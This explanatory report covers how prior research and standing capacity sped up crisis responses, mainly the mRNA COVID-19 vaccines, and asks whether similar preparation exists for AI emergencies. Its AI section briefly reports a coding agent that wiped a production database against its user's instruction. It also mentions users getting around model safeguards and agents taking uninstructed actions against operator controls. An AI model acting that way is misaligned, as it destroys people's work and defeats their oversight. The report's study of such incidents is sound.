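# How prior research and standing capacity make fast crisis responses possible, and whether they exist for AI emergencies

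## What does it mean for a crisis response to be prepared in advance?

Crisis preparedness is work by governments, companies and researchers that makes the response to a later emergency faster or better. Some of this work is plainly preparation, such as stockpiling masks, running fire drills or signing a contract that reserves time in a factory. But a biologist who studies an obscure virus, or a historian of bank failures, may also save other people months in a crisis that neither of them had in mind.

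Two famously quick crisis responses drew on earlier work. The first COVID-19 vaccine won emergency authorisation less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence became public, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened several new emergency lending programmes in 2008, some of them within days. The claim that preparation explains this speed can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires looking at how the time in a response is spent.

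### The stages of a response

Most crisis responses have six stages. Someone detects the problem, and someone with authority decides to act. Specialists design a remedy and test it. Then others produce it in quantity and deliver it to the people who need it.

The relative length of the stages varies from one crisis to the next. A vaccine needs long trials and large factories, while a central bank can create money at once and spends its time deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. It therefore helps to distinguish between decision time, which runs from the start of the crisis to the choice of a measure, and set-up time, which runs from that choice to the measure's first use.

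Other schemes divide the process differently. China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, from prevention to reconstruction, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts verification between detection and response, and splits the response into containment, which stops the damage from growing, and removal of the threat itself. Containment should be a separate stage in any such scheme because, if it works, delays in every later stage do less harm. The speed of containment therefore matters as well as the time to a finished remedy.

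Preparation saves time by letting people finish a stage of the response before the crisis begins, run stages at the same time instead of one after another, or get through a stage faster. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a plan from the vaccine research funder Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), relies on all three. It allots about five weeks to adapting a vaccine, eight to testing it and one to emergency approval. Five weeks would be enough only because developers would already have a well-studied prototype vaccine against a related virus. Trial networks with agreed procedures would speed up the testing, and manufacturers would expand production while the trials ran. Expanding production that early is an at-risk investment, meaning that someone spends the money before knowing whether the vaccine works.

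But responders can save some time without preparing in advance. CEPI also found that vaccine developers in 2020 cut the idle time between steps, such as handovers and waits for committee review, from about 12 months to under three weeks, largely by removing layers of management.

Institutions can also make decisions before a crisis. Stock exchanges, for example, set rules in advance that automatically halt trading when prices fall far enough. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit breakers for AI failures that unfold faster than people can deliberate.

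### A worked example

Suppose an unknown solvent gets into a city's water, and the remedy is a household filter. The city needs 10 days to detect the solvent and 5 to decide what to do. Engineers take 30 days to design the filter and 40 to test it. A manufacturer takes 45 days to equip a factory and 15 to make the filters, and delivery takes another 10. If each step starts only after the previous one ends, the filters arrive on day 155.

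If the manufacturer instead starts equipping the factory on the day of the decision, without waiting for the test, the factory is ready on day 60. It then stands idle for 25 days until the filter passes its test on day 85, and the filters arrive on day 110. Design and testing are now on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Equipping the factory is no longer on that path, so the filters would still arrive on day 110 even if the city had paid for a fully equipped factory years earlier.

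| Arrangement | Design and test (days) | Equipping the factory (days) | Filters arrive on day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step waits for the last | 70 | 45, after the test | 155 |
| Factory work alongside design and test | 70 | 45 | 110 |
| Same, but factory ready before the crisis | 70 | 0 | 110 |
| Factory work alongside, test cut to 20 days | 50 | 45 | 90 |
| Factory work alongside, design cut to 5 days | 45 | 45 | 85 |
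| Factory work alongside, both cuts | 25 | 45 | 85 |
| Both cuts, and factory ready before the crisis | 25 | 0 | 65 |

How many days a preparation saves depends on the rest of the response. The ready factory saves 45 days if each step starts only when the previous one ends, none if the factory work runs in parallel, and 20 if it runs in parallel and the engineers are quick. Savings also can't simply be added together. With the factory work running in parallel, the faster test alone saves 20 days and the faster design alone saves 25, but together they save only 25 because the response then has to wait for the factory.

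### Five things people prepare

The same city could have prepared in quite different ways. Prior research is knowledge that existed before the crisis, whatever the reason it was produced. In this case, it is published chemistry on which materials absorb this family of solvents. Prior research mainly shortens the design stage.

A platform is a method tested in advance in which only one part changes to fit the new threat. The city might have an approved filter housing that takes different inserts. Engineers would then design and test only the insert, and the factory could start making housings before anyone had chosen an insert. A platform can save time on design, testing and manufacturing, but only if an insert can solve the new problem.

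Pre-positioned capacity means the contracts, factories, stockpiles, people and institutions in place before a crisis. It costs money every year, including years without a crisis. CEPI wants "warm" vaccine factories, which would do other work or run at a low level so that they could switch to making vaccines for an outbreak within days.

A playbook is a reusable set of measures, with terms and procedures. In the city's case, it might settle who may order residents to stop drinking the water and who pays for the filters. It mainly reduces the time needed to make decisions. Playbooks also become outdated. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that a fixed set of US disaster scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape the official list of needed capabilities long after the threats had changed.

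A standing corps is a group of specialists, employed or on call in normal times, who can go to an emergency at once. These specialists are technically part of pre-positioned capacity, but unlike stockpiled supplies, they can resign, and they can also notice when the playbook does not fit and change it.

### Three claims about preparation and speed

People who say that preparation made a fast response possible may mean that it was necessary for the speed, that it was sufficient, or only that it sped up a response that would have happened anyway. Each claim needs different evidence.

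A claim that preparation was necessary has to specify a deadline. In the water example, nobody can deliver filters by day 65 without a factory that was ready beforehand, but many arrangements can deliver them by day 110 without one. Mengesha and colleagues apply two tests to government capabilities, and both are useful well beyond AI. The first is whether the capability is necessary, meaning that the response fails without it and no realistic substitute exists. The second is whether a competent government could put it to use in time with no specific preparation. To show that preparation was necessary, one has to show both that the response needed the capability and that nobody could have improvised it. A single response that was equally fast without the preparation, in otherwise similar conditions, would disprove that claim.

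A slow response by people who were well prepared shows that their preparation was not sufficient and that something else was missing. The ready factory was not sufficient for delivery by day 65, since with no other change it brings the date only to day 110. For the COVID-19 vaccines, CEPI cites a 2022 Wellcome Trust report that credits four factors: political will, very large sums of money, flexible regulators, and decades of earlier research. If that list is right, the research was not sufficient, and the argument is over how much the other three factors could have achieved without it.

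The claim that preparation only shortened the response is the most modest, but in some ways it takes the most work to support. It requires estimating how long each stage would have taken without preparation, then working out the critical path, because a stage can shrink by months without changing the end date. Comparing the response with past emergencies will usually overestimate the time saved by preparation, since money and urgency also differ.

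The modest claim can still matter a great deal, because in an epidemic or a bank run the harm grows while people wait, and a remedy that arrives two months late may do almost no good.

### Readiness for one threat and readiness for many

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues recount that the country had prepared for one, but its plans did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, which is how COVID-19 spread. They also note that 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and that the list of capabilities planners derived from them was also weighted toward terrorism. They argue that even the likeliest scenario will probably not unfold as predicted, so spending on one scenario alone is a poor investment.

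The alternative is to prepare things that would help in many emergencies. CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) calls for laboratories, trial sites and manufacturers that can respond to an emergency "whatever its source", though a vaccine laboratory would not help in a bank run. A stockpiled vaccine helps against one strain, a prototype against a family of viruses, a platform against many families, and a practised crisis team in almost any emergency. But once an emergency begins, the stockpile only has to be delivered, while the crisis team still has to carry out nearly the whole response.

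The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough picture of this trade-off for AI. They rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios. When they counted every capability that would help without doing serious harm elsewhere, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top. When they counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and the ability to contain an AI system's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Still, it is plausible that the preparations that help most often are seldom the ones that change the course of a crisis.

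### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event in which the misuse, failure or uninstructed action of an AI system threatens severe and widespread harm. This definition excludes slower harms such as job losses. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) similarly limits its subject to time-sensitive threats to national security.

One main kind of AI emergency is misuse, where people use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe one case where users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons, and another where a foreign power steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Older preparations partly carry over to misuse. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could improvise more of the response to AI-assisted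 biological and cyber attacks than to a loss of control.

Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. Many organisations may come to rely on AI agents, which use tools and act on their own to pursue a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, warns that errors can spread from agent to agent and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. In February 2026 it found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

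Loss of control is the hardest kind of AI emergency to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on systems that actively undermine control, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes people passively giving control away. The kinds of emergency can also overlap. Gruetzemacher classes runaway interactions between many agents as accidental loss of control, but they could equally count as cascading failure.

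The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that this arguably covers past incidents, such as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition would not cover that incident, because people easily regained control of the agent.

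US guidance also covers less severe events, which it calls control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes jointly from the country's standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA). (Some US government documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, without implying that its abilities exceed those of humans.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, since the agent was then following somebody's instructions.

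Stix and colleagues suggest treating loss of control as a scale. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but fall short of a national emergency, which they set at about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold borrowed from US risk planning. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. The boundaries are rough because the team reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to place on the scale.

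The definition determines what can be measured. Control incidents as the US agencies define them do happen, and researchers can measure how long people took to notice and stop them. The Safety Report's scenarios were still hypothetical when it was published, so evidence about readiness for them has to come from smaller incidents, drills, and other kinds of crises.

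## Which parts of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines existed before 2020?

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries instructions for making one protein from a virus. Cells in the arm use them to build the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it without exposure to the virus. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna made mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in 2020. Almost everything in them existed before the pandemic. The new part was the genetic sequence of the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Vaccine designers altered that protein slightly, using a change they had worked out on other coronaviruses by 2017.

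*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) lists four older inventions as indispensable: the technology for making vaccines out of mRNA, chemical changes that reduce the body's reaction to it, fatty particles that carry it into cells, and a spike protein that keeps its shape.

### Making the RNA and getting it into cells

Cells use mRNA as a working copy of a gene. Manufacturers can make it without living cells, by using an enzyme to copy a DNA template into RNA. To switch to another virus, they change the template and keep the rest of the process. Getting a protein vaccine into production typically takes more than a year because it needs a specially developed line of cells, while an RNA or DNA vaccine takes weeks, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues,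 2020), in which the Moderna vaccine's designers describe their work. Researchers first tried an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. The German company CureVac began the first human trial in 2013, with a rabies vaccine and money from the US Department of Defense, and Moderna tested an mRNA influenza vaccine in 2015.

Early mRNA vaccines failed because the body destroys foreign RNA, which many viruses are made of. RNA is a chain of four building blocks called nucleosides, and changing one of them, uridine, turned out to help. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania made synthetic mRNA that did not cause strong inflammation. In 2008 they showed that replacing uridine with the closely related pseudouridine also made the RNA more stable and helped cells produce more protein from it. Karikó had trouble getting funding for much of this time. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine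 uses a variant of pseudouridine in place of every uridine.

RNA is also fragile, and its negative charge makes it hard to get into a cell. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat, solve both problems by enclosing the RNA. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* lists four standard ingredients: a positively charged lipid that holds the RNA, cholesterol, a helper lipid and polyethylene glycol. The nanoparticles grew out of work on liposomes, simpler fatty bubbles known since the 1960s. Researchers first packed mRNA into liposomes in 1978. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered the nanoparticles, largely with Canadian government money.

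The same RNA chemistry and particles could have carried instructions for a protein from almost any virus. To make a coronavirus vaccine, researchers also had to know which protein to choose and in what form.

### How researchers learned to hold the spike still

The work on the spike goes back to 1966, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common childhood infection. The vaccine didn't protect the 21 children who received it. Most of them were hospitalized and two died, according to KFF Health News in *Government-Funded Scientists Laid the Groundwork for Billion-Dollar Vaccines*. Barney Graham, a virologist who later became deputy director of NIH's Vaccine Research Center, spent decades trying to understand what had gone wrong.

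Jason McLellan, a structural biologist, joined the center in 2008 to work on HIV. The HIV laboratory was full, so he set up near Graham on another floor, and he soon asked to work on something else. *They spent 12 years solving a puzzle* (Kramer, 2020) describes their collaboration. RSV enters cells using a fusion protein, which changes shape when it fuses with the cell. The early shape is unstable and can change irreversibly into the late one at any moment. Vaccine makers had been using the late shape, but antibodies against it are much worse at stopping an infection than antibodies against the early one.

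McLellan used X-ray crystallography to get the first picture of the protein's early, or prefusion, shape, then altered the protein so that it kept that shape. In animals, the altered protein produced 50 times more neutralising power than anything Graham had tried before, and the team published the work in 2013. In later human trials, the immune response rose about 14-fold with a prefusion RSV vaccine and about 2-fold with a postfusion one, according to Graham (2021), *Rapid (and Precise) COVID-19 Vaccine Development*, a set of conference slides.

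Coronavirus spikes change shape in a similar way. After Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease, appeared in 2012, Graham and McLellan tried the same approach on the MERS virus's spike but got stuck. In about 2015, a researcher in Graham's laboratory returned from Saudi Arabia with a respiratory infection. Everyone assumed it was MERS, but it was HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds and is much safer to work with. Andrew Ward's laboratory at Scripps Research imaged the HKU1 spike with cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to photograph frozen proteins, and the group published the structure in 2016.

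That structure let McLellan and his colleague Nianshuang Wang guess how to stabilise the MERS spike. They replaced two neighbouring amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid, in a link that has to refold when the spike changes shape. The prolines make that refolding much harder. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (Pallesen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that cells produced far more of the stabilised protein and that it triggered potent antibodies. Production rose about 50-fold, according to slides from Graham's talk *Prototype Pathogen Approach to Pandemic Preparedness* (2020). The same pair of prolines, known as 2P, also worked in the spikes of HKU1 and the original SARS virus.

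NIH and Moderna then put the stabilised MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine, which protected mice from an otherwise lethal dose of the virus. Corbett and colleagues also tested whether the vaccine could make the disease worse, as a vaccine had in 1966, by giving some mice too little to protect them fully. Those mice lost some weight and recovered, with no sign of worse disease.

By the end of 2019, the same people had a method for altering coronavirus spikes, evidence that it worked in several of them, and a manufacturer that had already made a vaccine with it. This was partly luck, since the structure might have come later if the infected researcher had caught something else. There was also little official enthusiasm for the subject. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *It took a weekend to design a COVID-19 vaccine* recounts that a reviewer of a 2016 grant application by McLellan and Ward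 doubted that a vaccine against coronaviruses in general would matter much.

### From genome to first injection in 66 days

In January 2020 Graham's laboratory and Moderna were preparing a demonstration to see how quickly they could take a vaccine for Nipah, a deadly virus spread by bats, into a clinical trial. On 7 January they learned that a coronavirus was causing the outbreak in Wuhan, and they switched the demonstration to the new virus. The table combines dates from Graham and from Corbett and colleagues, counted from the publication of the virus's genome.

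| Date in 2020 | Day | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | 0 | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 11 January | 1 | NIH researchers add the two prolines to the new spike's sequence |
| 13 January | 3 | NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's sequence |
| 14 January | 4 | Moderna receives the sequence for clinical-grade production |
| 4 February | 25 | NIH vaccinates the first mice |
| 7 February | 28 | Moderna fills vials with the vaccine |
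| 18 February | 39 | Mouse tests confirm an immune response |
| 2 March | 52 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a human trial |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives an injection |
| 29 May | 140 | A second, larger trial (phase 2) begins |
| 27 July | 199 | The main efficacy trial (phase 3) begins |
| December | about 330 | The FDA authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines |

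Earlier research nearly eliminated the design stage. The researchers used a computer to put the prolines into the new spike at the matching positions, without first testing whether they would work there. They did this before McLellan's laboratory solved the new spike's structure in February. *Proscan*, a paper on designing proteins with prolines, reports that 2P made that structure possible by holding the protein still enough to image. Without the earlier research, scientists would have had to solve the structure first and then work out where to put the prolines.

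Running steps in parallel also saved time. Moderna began producing the trial batch about three weeks before the first mouse got an injection, and it filled the vials 11 days before the mouse results came in. If the mice had responded badly, the batch would have been wasted. NIH and Moderna were more comfortable taking that risk because they had seen a nearly identical MERS vaccine work in mice.

But the 66 days were only about a fifth of the time to authorisation. Most of the rest was spent testing whether the vaccine worked in people, where the earlier research on spikes could help much less. Moderna's main trial had 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID-19 to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated.

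Pfizer and BioNTech consulted Graham about 2P around March and used it too. Their vaccine was about 95% effective in its main trial, and Moderna's was about 94% effective.

### How a vaccine platform saves time

*Novel Vaccine Technologies* (Graham, Mascola and Fauci, 2018) defines a platform as a way of making vaccines in which the production materials and cells, the production process, the purification, and the tests each batch must pass before release stay the same when the viral protein changes. Regulators can also draw on safety data from earlier vaccines made in the same way. Traditional vaccines made from weakened or killed viruses don't qualify, because each family of viruses needs its own growing conditions and purification. Graham, Mascola and Fauci estimated that developing a vaccine the traditional way typically takes 15 to 20 years from the discovery of the virus, even when it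 goes smoothly.

NIH had been using a DNA platform in outbreaks since 2003. With DNA vaccines, as with mRNA ones, the body's cells make the viral protein, so changing the vaccine mostly means changing a sequence. The three scientists compared how long four of these vaccines took from choosing a sequence to starting a first human trial. The last row adds Moderna's vaccine, measured the same way from 13 January.

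| Outbreak | Type of vaccine | Months from choosing the sequence to the first human trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS, 2003 | DNA | 20 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2006 | DNA | 11 |
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | DNA | 4 |
| Zika, 2016 | DNA | 3.25 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | mRNA | about 2 |

Most of the improvement came before 2010, well before 2P and before the first human trial of any mRNA vaccine. The COVID-19 vaccine was a bit over a month faster than the Zika vaccine. This suggests that practice with a platform matters a great deal, perhaps more than the choice of platform. Reuse helped with Zika in particular, since the Vaccine Research Center built that vaccine on the platform it had used for the related West Nile virus. But the table covers five vaccines against quite different viruses, and money and urgency also varied, so it can't separate these causes.

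It also doesn't show what happened after the first injection. A platform that gets candidates into trials quickly may only produce failures quickly, and a series of failed DNA vaccines helped lower the success rate of vaccine development in the decade to 2013. MERS served as the model for the COVID-19 vaccines, yet it still had no approved vaccine of its own in early 2026, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*.

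Before the pandemic, CEPI, which funds vaccine research, had asked for platforms that could deliver enough vaccine for a first trial within 16 weeks of a new pathogen's discovery. One applicant recalls in *Disease X ver1.0* that this was challenging, though an Australian team thought it could meet the target after seven years of work on its own method. Moderna had vials of its COVID-19 vaccine ready four weeks after the virus's genome was published.

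### What the earlier research cost

Lalani and colleagues tried to add up the US public money behind the four inventions. They used 121 patents and published histories of the vaccines to list 205 researchers, then searched for those researchers' papers on the relevant topics and looked up the 2,676 NIH grants that had supported them. A grant got one point if its lead scientist was on the list and a second if its title and abstract mentioned COVID-19 or one of the inventions. They read the abstracts of the grants with two points and judged 34 of these grants to be directly related to the vaccines.

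They added contracts from the Department of Defense and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that funds medical products for public health emergencies. In 2022 dollars, the government spent $337 million between 1985 and 2019. NIH provided $116 million of this and the Department of Defense $72 million. The remaining $148 million came from a single BARDA award to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine.

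The government spent about $31.6 billion more from January 2020 to March 2022. About $29.2 billion of that bought two billion doses in advance, about $2.3 billion paid for clinical trials, and only $108 million went to manufacturing and further research. About 1% of the $31.9 billion total was therefore spent before the pandemic. CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA COVID vaccines* wrongly places the whole total in the three decades before the pandemic in its opening sentence, then adds that only $337 million was spent in that period.

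In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021) at Bentley University reached a far larger figure for research before the pandemic, $17.2 billion in NIH spending from 2000 to 2019. But they were measuring something different, the funding behind ten technologies found among the 165 COVID-19 vaccine candidates of July 2020, including killed viruses, recombinant proteins and DNA. They searched for papers on each technology, found 51,530, and counted the NIH project funding linked to the 16% that acknowledged NIH support.

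According to Lalani and colleagues, only $943 million of the Bentley total was for mRNA vaccines. The Bentley team's choice to cover ten technologies therefore accounts for more than $16 billion of the difference. The $943 million is still about eight times the $116 million that Lalani and colleagues attribute to NIH. Most of that gap exists because the Bentley team included anything that matched a broad search, while Lalani and colleagues required a link to particular inventors and inventions.

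It's not obvious which count better estimates what the vaccines needed. The narrow count surely leaves out useful work, and Lalani and colleagues say $337 million is probably a substantial underestimate. They put another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, in an "indirectly related" category. They also left out funding from private companies, foundations and other governments, including the Canadian money behind lipid nanoparticles and German support for BioNTech's founders since the late 1990s. The broad count probably includes much work that made no difference to any COVID-19 vaccine.

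### Would the vaccines have come as quickly without it?

Lalani and colleagues conclude that the earlier investment made the vaccines possible, but their method can't really establish that. They started with successful vaccines and traced the funding backwards, which will turn up research behind any success. Measuring how reliably research leads to vaccines would also require tracing it forwards, including from projects that produced none. Kiszewski and colleagues offer a few such cases. Billions of dollars from NIH have not produced an approved HIV vaccine, whereas vaccines for Ebola and dengue were approved even though NIH had funded little of the published research on them.

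But HIV is a less clear counterexample than it seems. The effort to make an HIV vaccine brought McLellan to NIH and gave rise to the approach of designing vaccines from protein structures. Lalani and colleagues cite an argument that the $15 billion spent on HIV vaccines laid the groundwork for the COVID-19 ones. Someone judging that spending in 2019 by whether it had produced an HIV vaccine would have missed this benefit.

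Although 99% of the money came after the outbreak, most of it bought doses, and the bill for doses grows with the number of people to vaccinate. The split therefore doesn't show that emergency spending mattered far more than research. The guaranteed purchases did reduce the companies' risk, but getting from the first picture of the prefusion RSV protein, published in 2013, to the stabilised MERS spike of 2017 took about four years. It's hard to see how any sum of money could have squeezed that work into a few days in January 2020.

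Other COVID-19 vaccines are better evidence of what was necessary. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and Russia's Sputnik V, which use harmless viruses to deliver the spike's gene, both work without 2P. McLellan himself thinks leaving out the stabilisation might have reduced efficacy somewhat, but "it wouldn't be the difference between having a vaccine and not having a vaccine." Kramer reported at the end of 2020 that nobody had yet tested how much 2P contributed. China and India approved vaccines made from killed coronavirus, a much older method, and China rolled its vaccine out quickly on a large scale. These killed-virus vaccines are probably less effective than the mRNA ones.

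So some COVID-19 vaccine could have reached the public by 2021 without mRNA or 2P, but a trial on day 66 very likely required both. Kiszewski and colleagues note that mRNA candidates entered development months before those that used conventional methods, because developers could make them by standard procedures. The competing vaccines also relied on methods that existed before 2020, so no country got a COVID-19 vaccine quickly by inventing a new way of making vaccines. Researchers had already taken two MERS vaccines based on carrier viruses through first human trials, and killed-virus vaccines date back to the 1950s.

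The timing was also fortunate, since by one measure mRNA vaccines were only just maturing in 2020. Kiszewski and colleagues estimate a technology's maturity from the cumulative number of papers published on it, which tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then exponentially, then levelling off. They fit such a curve and call the point where growth slows most sharply the established point. In earlier work on drugs, few products succeeded before their technology had reached this point. The model was untested on vaccines, so its estimate is weak evidence, but it fits the history. If the same virus had emerged in 2010, no mRNA vaccine would have had any record in humans, and 2P would not yet have been developed.

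### Preparing for whole families of viruses

Graham and his colleagues want to repeat what worked for coronaviruses with every family of viruses that infects people, an approach they call the prototype-pathogen strategy. Researchers choose one or two representatives of a family and study them in depth to learn which protein to target, whether it needs stabilising, what kind of immune response protects against the disease, and which vaccine platform to use. They then make and test a vaccine for the representative. If a relative later causes an outbreak, they can apply the same findings to the new virus's genetic sequence, as they did when they used MERS research for COVID-19 vaccines.

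In 2021 Graham counted 26 virus families known to infect humans. He proposed developing vaccines for 30 prototype viruses and taking them all through first human trials. Researchers would also develop vaccines, but only as far as animal tests, for about 90 more viruses from the same families that might become more dangerous or spread more easily between people. The plan covered far more viruses than the usual priority lists, such as CEPI's, which at the time named only Lassa, Nipah and MERS.

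The plan assumes that what works for one member of a virus family will work for its relatives. 2P worked well across the group of coronaviruses that includes SARS, MERS and HKU1. The plan also assumes that the next dangerous virus will come from a family somebody has studied. Ivelin Georgiev, a Vanderbilt scientist who used to work at the Vaccine Research Center, credits the speed in 2020 to having designs for related viruses. Georgiev says a vaccine would probably take much longer for a virus unlike any seen before.

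The approach can fail even against a well-studied virus. HIV mutates so quickly that a single patient carries many different versions, and researchers have no natural recoveries to learn from. The new coronavirus was an easier target because it mutates more slowly than most RNA viruses, many patients recovered from it, and even its unaltered spike provokes a decent immune response. For a more difficult virus family, a prototype vaccine might save a lot of design work but still not lead to a vaccine that protects people.

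## Which contracts, factories and trial networks were ready in 2020, and did they save time?

Testing and mass-producing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far longer than designing it, and depended less on virology than on money, factories and trial staff. The US government had been trying for years to have these ready for an emergency. Some of what it paid for worked, but some failed badly.

### What BARDA does

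Few companies want to develop a product that may never be needed, such as a treatment for anthrax. From 2004, the US programme Project BioShield bought such products for the national stockpile. But a promise to buy the finished product doesn't help a company that runs out of money while developing it. Congress created BARDA to fund the stage between the end of initial testing and commercial manufacture (Miller, *New U.S. biodefense agency signed into law*). BARDA's *CBRN Activities* calls the shortage of money at this stage the "valley of death".

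According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* (2007), President George W. Bush signed the law in December 2006, and the motives for it included the anthrax letters of 2001, the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and fear of an influenza pandemic.

Moderna's COVID-19 contract of April 2020 shows how BARDA pays for development. BARDA agreed to reimburse the company's costs and pay a fixed fee, up to a total of about $483 million. The base period covered the work needed to apply for a full licence, and the government could choose whether to take up an option to fund the expansion of US manufacturing. The contract also reimbursed some of what Moderna had spent before signing. Options let BARDA stop funding a disappointing project, but they also mean that the government may spend far less than a contract's announced value.

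### What the Zika award had put in place

Lalani and colleagues seem to have counted the maximum value of the 2016 Zika award rather than the amount paid. The award is the largest item in their count of pre-pandemic spending, at $148 million in 2022 dollars. Moderna (2016) announced it as $8 million, with options that could bring it to $125 million, which is close to $148 million after adjusting for inflation. But in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, Hoge (2021), then Moderna's president, put the company's total grants from BARDA and the Defense Department's research agency before the COVID-19 awards at about $58 million. If that figure includes the Zika money, BARDA had paid less than half of the maximum, and the estimate of $337 million for all US spending before the pandemic is too high by tens of millions of dollars.

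The first $8 million paid for safety studies, formulation, manufacturing and a first human trial. Moderna took its first Zika candidate from idea to human trial in 12 months. It then developed a second, which produced about 20 times as many neutralising antibodies in animals, according to *mRNA lipid nanoparticle vaccines*. The second candidate was in its first human trial, with 120 adults, when COVID-19 appeared. No Zika vaccine has been approved yet.

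So the award didn't achieve its stated purpose, but it gave Moderna practice in making and testing a vaccine against an outbreak virus. It's hard to say how much this practice mattered, because Moderna also gained experience from its other work. In the two years before the pandemic, it made over 100 batches of mRNA for human trials. By February 2020 it had 12 products in trials and had enrolled more than 1,700 people, according to Moderna (2020). Its plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, opened in July 2018, and the company spent about $109 million on it in 2018 and 2019. Private investors and corporate partners supplied most of Moderna's money, more than $5 billion over ten years.

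Moderna's Norwood plant shipped the first COVID-19 vaccine batch 42 days after the vaccine's sequence was chosen. BARDA's COVID-19 award came later, on 16 April according to Moderna's *2020 Shareholder Letter*, a month after the first volunteer's injection. A working factory with experienced staff probably explains the 42 days better than BARDA funding alone.

### How Operation Warp Speed bought time

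Operation Warp Speed, a partnership that the US health and defence departments launched in May 2020, paid companies to overlap their trials and to expand production before the results were in. It backed six vaccines of three types so that one failure would not end the programme. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Moderna, for example, began its main trial in July while its 600-person second trial was still running.

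Manufacturing was a bigger risk. The Department of Defense (2020) ordered 100 million doses from Moderna in August, to be ready as soon as the vaccine proved successful and was authorised. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) shows that the government paid Moderna as it met production milestones, whether or not regulators had authorised the vaccine. Between March and November 2020, the government awarded about $12.8 billion to the six companies.

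Moderna brought in Lonza, a large contract manufacturer, in May 2020. Regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, and by the end of the month Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses. If it had waited for authorisation before expanding production, and the expansion had taken just as long, those doses would have arrived around the summer of 2021.

Even so, 17.8 million doses could fully vaccinate only about 9 million people, in a country with about 265 million adults. Officials expected to have enough for every adult by the end of May 2021. A larger factory would not have sped up authorisation, which depended on the trials. But after authorisation, production limited how quickly people could be vaccinated, and factories ready to make vaccine in bulk could have saved months.

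Pfizer and BioNTech took no US money for development. The government ordered 100 million doses from them in July 2020 for $1.95 billion, but paid only as authorised doses arrived. Their vaccine still won authorisation a week before Moderna's. A vaccine could therefore be ready by December without US development money, at least from a company that could pay for its own trials and make the vaccine in its own factories. Neither Moderna nor BioNTech had ever sold a product, but BioNTech had Pfizer as a partner and money from the German government. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that private investors also put $270 million into BioNTech in a single funding round in 2018. The July order helped Pfizer too, by guaranteeing a buyer if the vaccine worked.

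Much of the American effort combined something old with something improvised:

| Part of the response | In place before 2020 | Improvised in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderna's production | Norwood plant and its staff | Bulk production at Lonza, vial filling at Catalent |
| Pfizer's production | Pfizer's own factories and staff | Large-scale mRNA production |
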